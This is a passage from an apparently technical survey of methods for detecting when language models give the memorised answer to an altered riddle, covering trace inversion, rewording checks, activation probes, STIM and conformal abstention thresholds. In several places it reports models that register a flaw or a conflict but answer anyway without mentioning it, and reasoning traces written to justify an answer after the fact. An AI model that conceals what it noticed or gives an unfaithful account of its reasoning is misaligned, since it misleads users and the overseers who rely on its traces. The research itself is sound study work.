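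They tested this on questions about film casts and book authors, using answers from three models. The best variant of their method beat SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with repeated samples, in all six cases, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 against 0.69 to 0.82. A reader can infer a lot about which film a question named from a list of actors, but almost nothing about a boat problem from an answer such as "12 hours", so this approach suits riddles better than arithmetic.

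### Whether one changed word is enough

Even a correct reconstruction of the familiar riddle differs from the Monday version by only one word, so their embeddings could be too similar for the first comparison to find a mismatch. In an example from *Answering the Wrong Question*, the original question asked who "was not comfortable using the phone", and the reconstruction asked who was more likely not to be comfortable using it. Granite Guardian detected the difference, but embedding similarity did not.

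Used alone, embedding similarity had the highest abstain accuracy on the mathematics and knowledge datasets, averaging 84% across the four models, but its accuracy was only about 60% on the bias and safety datasets. *Answering the Wrong Question* explains that embeddings work well when a model invents substantial details, but poorly when the difference is subtle. For example, changing Monday to Friday barely alters the wording but changes the answer.

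Xue and colleagues provide more evidence that similarity is a coarse measure. On five of their seven sets of problems, the average similarity between original and reconstructed problems was between 92 and 94 out of 100, although ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 77% to 90%. SVAMP, the set with the lowest accuracy, had an average similarity of 94.

If the embedding comparison misses the changed day, both of the other methods must detect it for the vote to catch it. The language model could reasonably classify the two riddles as having the same framing, intent and context. Granite Guardian should flag the Friday departure, because the original doesn't support it. But if the reconstruction leaves out the day of departure, the original supports everything in it, and Granite Guardian has nothing to flag.

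RCoT avoids both difficulties by splitting the original and reconstructed problems into lists of conditions. A language model checks whether each condition on one list follows from the other list, and vice versa, then compares the two questions. For the cowboy riddle, the model would check whether "leaves on Monday" follows from a list in which he leaves on Friday. It would also detect a missing day.

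Xue and colleagues had ChatGPT revise its solutions whenever it found a discrepancy between the original problem and a reconstruction of it. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 79% with no check and 82% when it compared the two problems condition by condition, but 74% when it compared them as a whole. In one case, the original asked how many groups of three Rebecca could make from her eggs, while the reconstruction grouped her bananas and marbles too. ChatGPT judged the whole problems equivalent, but it detected the difference when it compared the conditions one by one.

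### Asking the question another way

A second check is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector of this kind for errors that a model repeats every time. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 said three times that 3691 is not a prime number, and gave false divisors. When asked whether the number's only factors were itself and one, the model correctly said yes. Rewording would expose a recalled answer that repeated sampling missed only if that answer also stayed the same across samples but changed with the wording.

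SAC3 has a language model write ten equivalent questions and discard any whose meaning has changed. The model under test answers each one, and another prompt compares each question and answer with the original pair. The comparison includes the questions because "yes, it is prime" and "no, it has no other factors" agree despite their opposite first words. The score is the share of pairs that disagree with the original. The table compares its AUROC with that of checking ten sampled answers to the original question, using GPT-3.5.

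| Questions | Same question, ten samples | Ten rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The first two results probably exaggerate the benefit. Every number in the first set is prime, and the correct answer to every question about senators is no, so the method would look nearly perfect if rewording merely made the model more likely to say yes to the first set and no to the second. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the wrong answers themselves. The gain of about 0.07 on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions is a better guide, because those sets contain varied factual questions and the model generated the answers.

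Rewording may help less on altered problems. A paraphrase of the Monday version may still be recognisable as the riddle, so agreement between the two answers proves little. Changing the setting removes more of the familiar details. Suppose an engineer arrives at a factory on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Monday. The reasoning is the same, but there is no cowboy and no horse. If the model counts the days for the engineer but uses the horse's name to explain the cowboy's stay, it has probably answered the original riddle. If it invents a trick for both, the comparison won't reveal the error.

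Malek and colleagues moved unpuzzles to new settings, and the resulting scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors such a change exposes. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher in the new settings, so at least 28% of its errors in the familiar settings became correct answers. The same calculation gives minimums between 15% and 36% for the other eight models. The selection of problems probably inflated these figures, and the scores don't measure how often a correct answer became wrong, which would cause a false alarm.

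### Cost, unreliable traces and the choice of judge

Trace Inversion prompts the language model three times and also runs two smaller models. This takes more computation than generating a single answer but less than generating ten samples for semantic entropy. RCoT used an average of 1,831 tokens per problem, about a third of the 5,615 needed to take a majority vote over 30 solutions. The full version of SAC3, which adds a second model, needs three times as many answers as ordinary sampling, plus the rewording and comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found little benefit beyond five rewordings and suggest using two to four. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), which uses the rewording check as a baseline for newer models, cites a range of two to five.

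A more serious objection is that a reasoning trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* itself cites research that found such mismatches. A model could settle on the horse immediately and then write a justification to fit the new facts, such as "he left on Monday, riding a horse named Friday". The question reconstructed from that trace would match the one the model was given, so the check would miss the error. The check could also flag a correct answer, such as the one o1 gave to the altered chameleon puzzle after reworking the familiar proof.

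Trace Inversion only needs the trace to show which problem the model was solving, not to be a full record of the computation. A trace that has the cowboy leaving on Friday is a good reason to distrust the answer, even if the model reached that answer in some other way.

Using the same model as judge is also risky, because a model that missed Monday when it answered may miss it again when it compares the questions. It may also reconstruct the familiar riddle from a sound trace, causing a false alarm. *Answering the Wrong Question* warns that methods relying on several language models can suffer from shared errors and from models' preference for their own output. Trace Inversion is only partly protected from these problems. The embedding model and Granite Guardian are independent of the original model, but all three comparisons use a reconstruction that the original model writes.

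Using a second model has had mixed results. When Yehuda and colleagues used a single model to reconstruct questions about books, GPT-3 gave the best results, whether the answers came from GPT-3 itself or from either of two Llama 2 models. The reconstructing model's ability seems to have mattered more there than its independence from the answering model. When Zhang and colleagues had a second model, Guanaco-33B, answer the reworded questions, AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.880 on HotpotQA but fell from 0.772 to 0.727 on Natural Questions. A second model may be less useful on famous riddles, because all nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested did worse on the altered versions.

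A simple program could do part of the comparison without a language model. It could list the days, numbers and negations in the original and reconstructed questions and flag any that differ. It would catch a change from Monday to Friday every time, but would also flag harmless differences, such as "72 hours" in place of "three days".

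## Whether the conflict shows in the reasoning or inside the model

A model that restates the Monday version correctly and then explains it with the horse can pass a check that compares the question it restated with the one it was given. The word "Monday" must still have affected its computation, because the model copied it. A model has *registered* an altered detail if the detail changes its computation, whether or not it changes the answer. If models usually register the detail, a detector might find signs of conflict in the reasoning trace or the internal activations even when every sampled answer is the horse.

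### Doubt in people who give the intuitive answer

Psychologists have studied whether people register the details that their answers ignore. Kahneman and Frederick thought that people who answer an easier question than the one they were asked usually don't realize it. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, 2013) tested this on 248 students with the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10, which would be right if the bat cost $1. In a control version, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so there is no "more than" to overlook. The students rated their confidence after each problem.

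Only 21% of the students solved the standard problem, and nearly all the others gave the intuitive answer. In contrast, 98% solved the control. Students who gave the intuitive answer were less confident in it than in their answer to the control. The difference between the two versions explained 23% of the variation in their confidence ratings that remained after accounting for consistent differences between people.

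*Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem* (Machalani, Gallant and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 264 students. This time half solved the standard problem, perhaps because some had seen it before. Among the 44% who gave the intuitive answer, confidence dropped by almost the same amount as in the original experiment, explaining about 22% of the variation. Students who solved the problem were about equally confident on both versions.

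*Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011) had already reported such a drop on other classic problems, including ones of the same type as the Linda problem. According to *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* (2023), people who give the intuitive answer also take longer on the conflicting version and show more activity in brain regions associated with detecting conflict. They seem to notice the conflicting detail even though they don't use it in their answer.

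An intuitive wrong answer can feel convincing even if people are less confident in it than in a correct answer to an easy problem. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2023) predicts that people will be more confident in a wrong answer if it is the intuitive one than if the problem has no intuitive answer. A confidence threshold that catches errors on problems with no intuitive answer might then miss many substitutions.

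The closest equivalent studies of language models measure which answer a model gives rather than how confident it is. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tests a system called Jev on 150 questions with a tempting wrong answer, and on control versions in which the tempting answer is right. Jev chose the correct option for 99% of the first set and 96% of the controls, so it made too few errors to study its confidence in them.

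*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) has models imitate human personas. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the intuitive wrong answer to a third of the questions in one set, and turning off its thinking mode removed most of these errors. People often get such questions wrong, so the errors may have been part of the imitation and are weak evidence of substitution.

The bat-and-ball design would work well for altered problems, with the original riddle as the control. In the simplified calculation used earlier, the log-odds of the horse are *a* on the original and *a* − *b* on the Monday version, so subtracting the second from the first gives *b*, the effect of the changed word. Suppose the model gives the horse a probability of 99.3% on the original and 95.3% on the Monday version. The log-odds fall from about 5 to 3, so "Monday" has clearly affected the model, but few systems would abstain at 95% confidence.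 Researchers would need token probabilities or a great many samples to measure such a small drop in probability. A user who has only the altered version couldn't make the comparison.

### Models that notice a flaw and answer anyway

Some of the best evidence from reasoning traces concerns unanswerable problems. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models competition mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key figure. They prompted the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, but the models still often failed to abstain. Sometimes the models invented the missing detail or kept reconsidering the problem until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

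A problem about an appliance sold through a television advertisement left out the handling charge, and one model supplied a figure of $9.99 and answered anyway. Since the problems came from published competitions, the model may have partly remembered the figure from the original, which would make this close to a substitution. Liu and colleagues did not test whether it had.

To test whether the models had recognised the flaw, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. The model correctly replied "I don't know" at least once in more than half of the traces that ran out of tokens, and in some of those that ended with an invented answer. The researchers also asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable, and it often could. But the wording of that request implies that the question is flawed, so a correct explanation may show only that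 the model can find the flaw when told to look for one. The immediate answers are better evidence, although the model had several chances in each trace to say "I don't know".

Liu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to classify questions as answerable or unanswerable from the model's activations during reasoning. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. Some of that accuracy may come from the written reasoning, because if a model has just written that the problem lacks information, its activations will reflect those words. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the text would show how much the activations add.

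They then used the probe to intervene. When it classified a question as likely to be unanswerable, the software inserted a warning about missing information and an instruction not to guess. On 284 unanswerable problems, abstention rates across the five models rose from 17–54% to 61–78%. Accuracy on 284 answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

They compared the probe with triggers based on the answers the model gave when interrupted. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable problems on which each model abstained.

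| Trigger for the intervention | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17 | 21 | 47 |
| Probe | 61 | 74 | 75 |
| One "I don't know" when interrupted | 53 | 42 | 67 |
| Three in a row | 48 | 36 | 62 |
| "I don't know" with high probability | 37 | 31 | 64 |

The probe did better than the confidence trigger on all three models, which suggests that activations can carry a usable signal when output probabilities are less helpful. But most of the improvement came from traces that would otherwise have run out of tokens. The share of problems with an invented answer, the error most like substitution, fell from 28% to 16%, from 25% to 15% and from 17% to 12%, so more than half of these errors remained.

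Applying the method to altered problems would require a new probe, because the Monday version isn't missing anything. The inserted instruction would also have to prompt the model to reread the problem instead of abstaining. A developer would need access to the model's activations and the ability to interrupt its output.

Other studies find that models detect more conflicts than they mention. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gives models two persona instructions that can't both be followed. Models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked whether the instructions were compatible, but in 22% when carrying out the task, where another 36% hinted at tension. As with Liu and colleagues' request for an explanation, the direct question may have prompted the models to look for a conflict.

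*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests models on prompts with claims that contradict what they learned in training, and only about a third of responses flag the contradiction. Gemini and two open-weight models mention it more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user, while Claude does the reverse. A monitor would have to read both to catch every mention.

Responses that flagged the contradiction to the user were also more likely to keep the answer learned in training. A response that notes how a riddle differs from the usual version might therefore be more likely to give the usual version's answer, though neither study tested altered problems. Checking for such remarks requires only the text of the response.

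### Where in the response to measure uncertainty

Written reasoning can make a final answer look more certain than it should. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models gave their chosen option a higher probability after writing out their reasoning, even when that option was wrong.

The first word of a reasoning trace can set the approach a model takes. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) made several small reasoning models begin their traces with different words. "Okay" and "Alright" tended to produce long traces with self-checking, while "To" led to shorter, more direct ones. The choice of opening changed accuracy on standard mathematics problems by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8.

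One set of problems, similar to altered problems, consists of ordinary-looking sums in an unusual number base, such as 66 + 50 in base 7, where the answer is 146. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote a short trace and answered 116, the ordinary base-10 sum. The model had accounted for the change of base in its trace, where it correctly divided 11 by 7 and noted the remainder of 4, but it then left the 4 out of its answer. When made to start with "Okay", the same model found the right answer and checked it.

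Nguyen and colleagues report that openings of this kind improved results on such sums by up to 60%. They don't count how many of the wrong answers were base-10 sums, so some could be ordinary mistakes. Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. A smaller model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its trace began with "The", but its reasoning led to Thessaloniki when the trace began with "Okay".

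By default, the models tended to use short traces for the unusual sums and long ones for capitals, the opposite of what worked best. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to training examples that show a successful approach without explaining why it was the right choice, so the model learns to pick an approach based on irrelevant features of the wording.

They tested this explanation by training two small models on chains of equations. The first step was a choice between two branches, only one of which led to the variable in the question. As training continued, the models became much more confident at that step, and by the end they were highly confident in wrong branches as well as right ones. Listing the same equations in a different order could change which branch a model took. When the training solutions included a reason for the choice, the models solved nearly every problem in at least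 one of eight attempts, and the share they solved did not decline with further training.

The best place to measure entropy is at the early tokens where possible answers diverge, but it can mislead even there. Low entropy isn't reassuring if the model is just as confident on wrong branches. High entropy may be harmless if the model is only choosing between "Okay" and "Alright", since its reasoning will probably be much the same after either.

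A better test would be to make the model continue from several different openings and compare the answers. If a model starts with "Okay" 90% of the time and "To" the other 10%, ten ordinary samples could easily all start with "Okay". Making five of the ten start with "To" would show whether the answer depends on the opening. Those samples would no longer reflect the model's own probabilities, so estimating its semantic entropy would require weighting each answer by how likely its opening was.

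Nguyen and colleagues used a similar method to find correct answers, sampling evenly from the eight most likely first tokens. After one round of training, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 34% of a set of school mathematics problems at least once in eight attempts with this method, compared with 26% when the temperature was raised to 1.3 instead. In the model trained longest, for eight rounds, the difference shrank to 48% against 46%. The method requires control over the first token of the trace, which open models allow but a chat service may not.

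A model's activations may also show that it has settled on an approach too early. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured Qwen3-8B's *attention entropy* (how widely it spreads its attention over earlier tokens) on tasks with many correct answers, such as listing every possible timetable. Attention entropy in the middle layers was lower with thinking mode off, when the model was also more overconfident that its list was complete. However, the two modes differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that low attention entropy is a sign of error. The tasks were also not altered versions of familiar problems, and the measurement needs access to the model's internals.

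### Tracing tokens back to the training text

Another approach is to measure how closely each token follows patterns in the training text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called STIM in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. At each position, STIM takes the model's 20 most probable tokens and counts how often each appears in the training data alongside certain words from the context. It then calculates the rank correlation between these counts and the tokens' probabilities. A score near 1 means that the probabilities follow the counts closely, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated.

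STIM calculates this score for three kinds of context and takes the highest:

- *Local* context is the run of words immediately before the token.
- *Long-range* context is the five tokens in the prompt that influenced the choice most.
- *Mid-range* context is the five most influential tokens in what the model has already written.

In one example, a model miscounts how often a fruit appears in a list and writes "5". The "5" has a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The words just before it are often followed by "5" in the training data, so a common phrase seems to have influenced the number more than the list did. In the Monday version of the riddle, "horse" would probably have a high long-range score, because the prompt contains words that often appear with it.

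Li and colleagues tested STIM on OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics word problems, formulas, counting and capitalising book titles. For each wrong answer, a separate model found the first faulty step, and GPT-4o identified up to three wrong tokens in it. The table shows what percentage of the tokens with the highest STIM scores were among these wrong tokens, averaged over the tasks.

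| Tokens checked | Precision, STIM | Precision, random | Recall, STIM | Recall, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 14.2 | 28.8 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 29.5 | 56.6 | 38.4 |

Precision here is the number of wrong tokens found, divided by the most that could have been found with that many guesses. Recall is the share of faulty steps in which STIM found at least one wrong token. With a single guess the two are equivalent, but the published figures are 31.2% and 28.8%, so differences of a few points don't mean much. STIM was still about twice as good as chance with one guess. It did best on word problems, with a precision of 45.5% compared with 15.8% for random guessing.

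These figures don't show that STIM can detect a wrong answer, because the analysis started with steps already identified as wrong. Using STIM as a detector would be difficult, because interpreting its score would require already knowing whether the problem was familiar or altered. On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones, but the pattern reversed on less common versions of the same tasks. A high score suggests recall, which is a good sign on a familiar problem but a bad one on an altered problem.

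Li and colleagues made less common word problems, which are similar to altered problems, by giving standard school exercises larger numbers, decimals or numbers in base 2. The model's accuracy fell from 82% to 26%. Harder arithmetic probably explains part of that drop, and they don't report how many of the wrong answers were answers to the original exercises.

On these problems, local context was the strongest influence for 47% of the wrong tokens, and the prompt for only 23%. Much of what STIM detects may therefore be the influence of common phrases rather than recall of a whole problem. The method also requires a searchable copy of the training data. Li and colleagues knew of only two model families that provide one, OLMo and Pythia, so STIM can't be used on most commercial models.

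### Probes for conflict and recall

Activations could reveal a conflict that doesn't affect the text or the samples. Tan and colleagues' probe caught many errors that models repeated in every sample, but it was trained on factual questions to detect incorrect answers in general.

Other probes test for conflict itself. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) compares a model's activations on pairs of inputs, one containing a conflict and the other consistent. For most types of conflict, activations in the middle and later layers separated the two with an AUROC above 0.85. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes types of conflict in models that also process images. The probe multiplies the activations at one token by a learned matrix to produce four scores. One score is for no conflict,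 and the other three are for conflicts between the image and the model's prior knowledge, the image and the text, and prior knowledge and the text.

The last type is the closest to the Monday version, in which the cowboy leaves on Monday instead of on Friday as in the familiar riddle. But leaving on Monday doesn't contradict any fact. It only differs from the familiar riddle, so a probe trained on contradictions might not respond to it.

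Any probe for altered problems would also need careful controls. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that high probe accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model's activations contain the relevant knowledge, and it compares each probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the question. A probe trained on original and altered riddles could score well by learning which words appear in the altered ones. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines whether a probe meant to detect correct answers might instead detect the model's opinion of its answer. Such a probe would miss a recalled answer that the model judged to be correct.

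Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), whose work Li and colleagues cite, argue that a single direction in a model's activations mediates between recall and reasoning. A direction is a fixed pattern across the activations, and a probe can measure how strongly it is present at each token. Strong signs of recall on the Monday version would be a reason for suspicion, but as with STIM, the original riddle should produce the same signs along with a correct answer.

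To avoid this problem, researchers could train a probe only on altered problems, using some replies that give the recalled answer and others that give the right one, and then test it on puzzles left out of the training set. If the probe worked on those puzzles, it would show that the activations distinguish a recalled answer from a correct one even when the model is equally confident in both. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have registered the changed detail in a form that a simple probe can't read. All of these probes require access to activations, which developers have for their own models but people using a chat service do not.

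## Whether an abstention threshold carries over to altered problems

Repeated sampling, reconstructed questions and probes all produce scores that a system can compare with a threshold to decide whether to abstain. A threshold set on ordinary questions may let through too many recalled answers. The error rate among the altered problems the system answers can even be higher than if it never abstained.

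### How a threshold trades coverage for accuracy

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then set out the best rule for rejecting an input. In the cost model that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* attributes to Chow, the aim is to minimise the expected cost of errors and rejections. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If p is the probability that the system's best answer is right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Chow's rule is to answer when

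1 − p ≤ c.

If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as referring the patient to a doctor, c is 0.1, and the system should answer only when p is at least 0.9.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. A model that gives the horse a probability of 0.95 on the Monday version has made such an error, and under Chow's rule it would answer. A stricter threshold for altered problems might help, but the system would first have to detect that a problem was altered.

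Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, have the user choose an error rate instead of costs, which can be hard to state. (Their example is an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.) Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers question x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then, averaging over all the questions the system might get,

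coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) g(x)] ÷ E[g(x)].

The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk at each level of coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes choosing a point on the curve either by capping the risk and maximising coverage or by fixing the coverage and minimising risk.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a labelled sample to search for a threshold intended to keep the error rate on answered questions below a chosen limit. For each threshold it tries, their algorithm calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, because the rate in the sample may be lower by chance. If a system answers 800 sample questions and gets 40 wrong, its observed error rate is 5%, but a developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 6.5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they set the limit at 1% and allowed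 a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. The system then answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

The calculation assumes that the sample and the later questions are independent draws from the same distribution, but it assumes nothing about the quality of the confidence score.

### What conformal abstention guarantees

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied a guarantee of this kind to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their system samples several replies to a question and asks the model which ones match. It picks the reply with the most matches, uses the number of matches as the score, and abstains if the score is below a threshold λ.

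To set λ, a developer needs a *calibration set* of n questions with known answers. Let L(λ) be the share of those n questions that the system answers wrongly, counting an abstention as no error. The method uses the lowest λ for which

(n × L(λ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. The extra 1 counts the next question as an error in advance. With λ set this way, the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn.

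This risk is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If a system gets 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 40 wrong, the risk under the conformal method is 4%, but the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given, is 5%. If the system answered only 50 questions and got 40 wrong, the first figure would still be 4%, although 80% of its answers would be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead bounds the selective risk, which users are more likely to care about.

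The conformal guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one pool satisfy this. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), for example, thresholds set on one random half of a test set gave abstention rates on the other half that were within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. That test measured how often the system abstained rather than how often it was wrong, and both halves had the same mix of questions.

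An altered riddle is not exchangeable with a calibration set of ordinary questions, so the abstention threshold's guarantee doesn't cover it. Adding altered problems to the set in realistic proportions would restore the guarantee, but only on average over all questions. Tomov and colleagues' theorem has the same limit.

### An example with 1,200 questions

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 ordinary questions and picks a confidence threshold at which it answers 800 of them and gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Users then ask those questions and 200 altered problems, half of which the model would get wrong if it answered them all. Because the model is often confident in recalled answers, 90 of the 100 wrong answers pass the threshold, but only 60 of the 100 right ones do. The error rate among the altered problems it answers is therefore 60%.

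| Questions | Asked | Answered | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| Altered | 200 | 150 | 90 | 75% | 60% |
| All | 1,200 | 950 | 130 | 79% | 13.7% |

Abstention raises the share of wrong answers among those given to altered problems from 50% to 60%, because the system withholds 40 right answers and only 10 wrong ones. Overall coverage falls by only one percentage point, so a developer who monitored the abstention rate would see almost nothing unusual.

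The overall risk depends on how common altered problems are. With 20 of them instead of 200, and the same acceptance rates, the overall risk would be 6%. A developer could easily attribute the extra percentage point to chance, but 60% of the answers to altered problems would still be wrong.

If 30 of the wrong answers passed the threshold instead of 90, risk on the altered problems would be 33%, still far above the target but better than the 50% without abstention. The score would be ranking right answers above wrong ones, so a stricter threshold might reduce the risk further. In the original example, the score ranks wrong answers above right ones, with an AUROC of 0.35 on the altered problems when treated as an accept-or-reject signal. A stricter threshold is unlikely to help there unless the ranking reverses among the most confident answers.

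### When abstaining makes accuracy worse

Abstention can have this effect on real data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading feature usually goes with the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. Familiar wording may mislead a language model in a similar way, since it usually goes with the familiar answer.

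As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy had mixed results:

- On CelebA, where models classify hair colour and gender is the misleading feature, its accuracy fell.
- On the chest X-rays and two other datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

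Jones and colleagues explain these results using the *margin*, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. At a threshold τ, the system gives right answers to questions with margins of τ or more, gives wrong answers to those with margins of −τ or less, and abstains on the rest. If F(m) is the share of questions with margins up to m, accuracy among the answers is

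A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) ÷ (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

They prove that raising the threshold never lowers a model's accuracy on the problems it still answers if its accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and never improves it if that accuracy is below 50%. The proof assumes that the margins have a symmetric distribution that meets a technical condition on its shape, as a bell curve does.

The same abstention threshold could lower one model's accuracy on altered problems and raise another's. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35% of Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86%. Jones and colleagues define confidence as half the log-odds of the chosen answer when there are two options, so a threshold of 1 is a probability of 0.88. Suppose each model abstained below that threshold, and its margins (its confidence, counted as negative when the answer is wrong) followed a bell curve with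 a standard deviation of 1. Opus's accuracy on the riddles it answered would then fall to about 24%, and Gemini's would rise to about 97%. These figures are illustrations, because nobody has published the models' confidence on these riddles.

By the same definition, when there are only two possible answers, the margin on an altered problem is (*b* − *a*)/2, where *a* is the effect of the familiar wording on the log-odds of the horse and *b* is the effect of the changed detail. If the margins are symmetric in the way the proof requires, abstention helps when the changed detail outweighs the familiar wording on more than half of the altered problems, and does harm when this happens on fewer than half.

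In the example with 1,200 questions, accuracy on the altered problems before any abstention is 50%, which is exactly on the boundary. If the margins were distributed symmetrically, accuracy would stay at 50% at every threshold. It falls to 40% because the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model could therefore answer most altered problems correctly and still lose accuracy by abstaining, if its few errors were its most confident answers.

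One remedy is to train the model with *group distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the training loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Jones and colleagues found that models trained this way had similar accuracy across groups, and that accuracy then improved in every group as the threshold rose. The method requires training examples labelled by group, so a developer would need a large and varied set of altered problems. Training on that set might reduce substitution directly.

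### When confidence falls, but not far enough

A model's confidence may also rank its answers roughly correctly on unfamiliar questions but be too high overall. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, found this with BERT, an early language model, which they trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They tested it on mixtures of questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets.

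When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single threshold applied to both kinds of question therefore accepted too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar ones. On either kind alone, the model's probability worked about as well as the alternative that Kamath and colleagues developed, so the difficulty came mainly from mixing the two.

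The alternative is a *calibrator*, a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its inputs are the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another dataset, then tested it on a mixture that included a third dataset it had not seen. The table shows the percentage of the mixture that each method could answer at a given accuracy.

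| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Best possible ranking of the same answers | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The full calibrator recovered 29% of the gap between the model's probability and a perfect ranking at 80% accuracy, and 18% at 90%.

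The calibrator would probably help less on altered problems. When Kamath and colleagues removed passage length from its inputs, the share of questions it could answer at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage length varies between datasets, so the calibrator may partly have learned to recognise where a question came from. Length would not distinguish the Monday version from the original riddle, because the two are equally long. The calibrator also helped most when its training dataset resembled the test dataset. Training on one set of trivia questions with web passages helped with another such set, but no other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several places. A calibrator for altered problems may therefore need to be trained on altered problems.

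Kamath and colleagues also tried using low confidence to identify unanswerable questions that looked much like ordinary ones. The calibrator scored 54.0% and the model's probability 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that gave the same response every time. Altered problems are answerable, but they also look ordinary, so low confidence may not identify them reliably either.

A more recent test, *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), had similar limits. It used small language models that choose from a fixed list of options. Saeed and colleagues set thresholds using ordinary questions and two kinds of changed data, then tested those thresholds on other changes, such as new subjects or a list without the correct option. With a target risk of 10%, thresholds on the model's highest probability missed the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. Thresholds on a learned score that combined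 several measures of uncertainty missed it in 3 to 5. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes that the calibration data don't represent.

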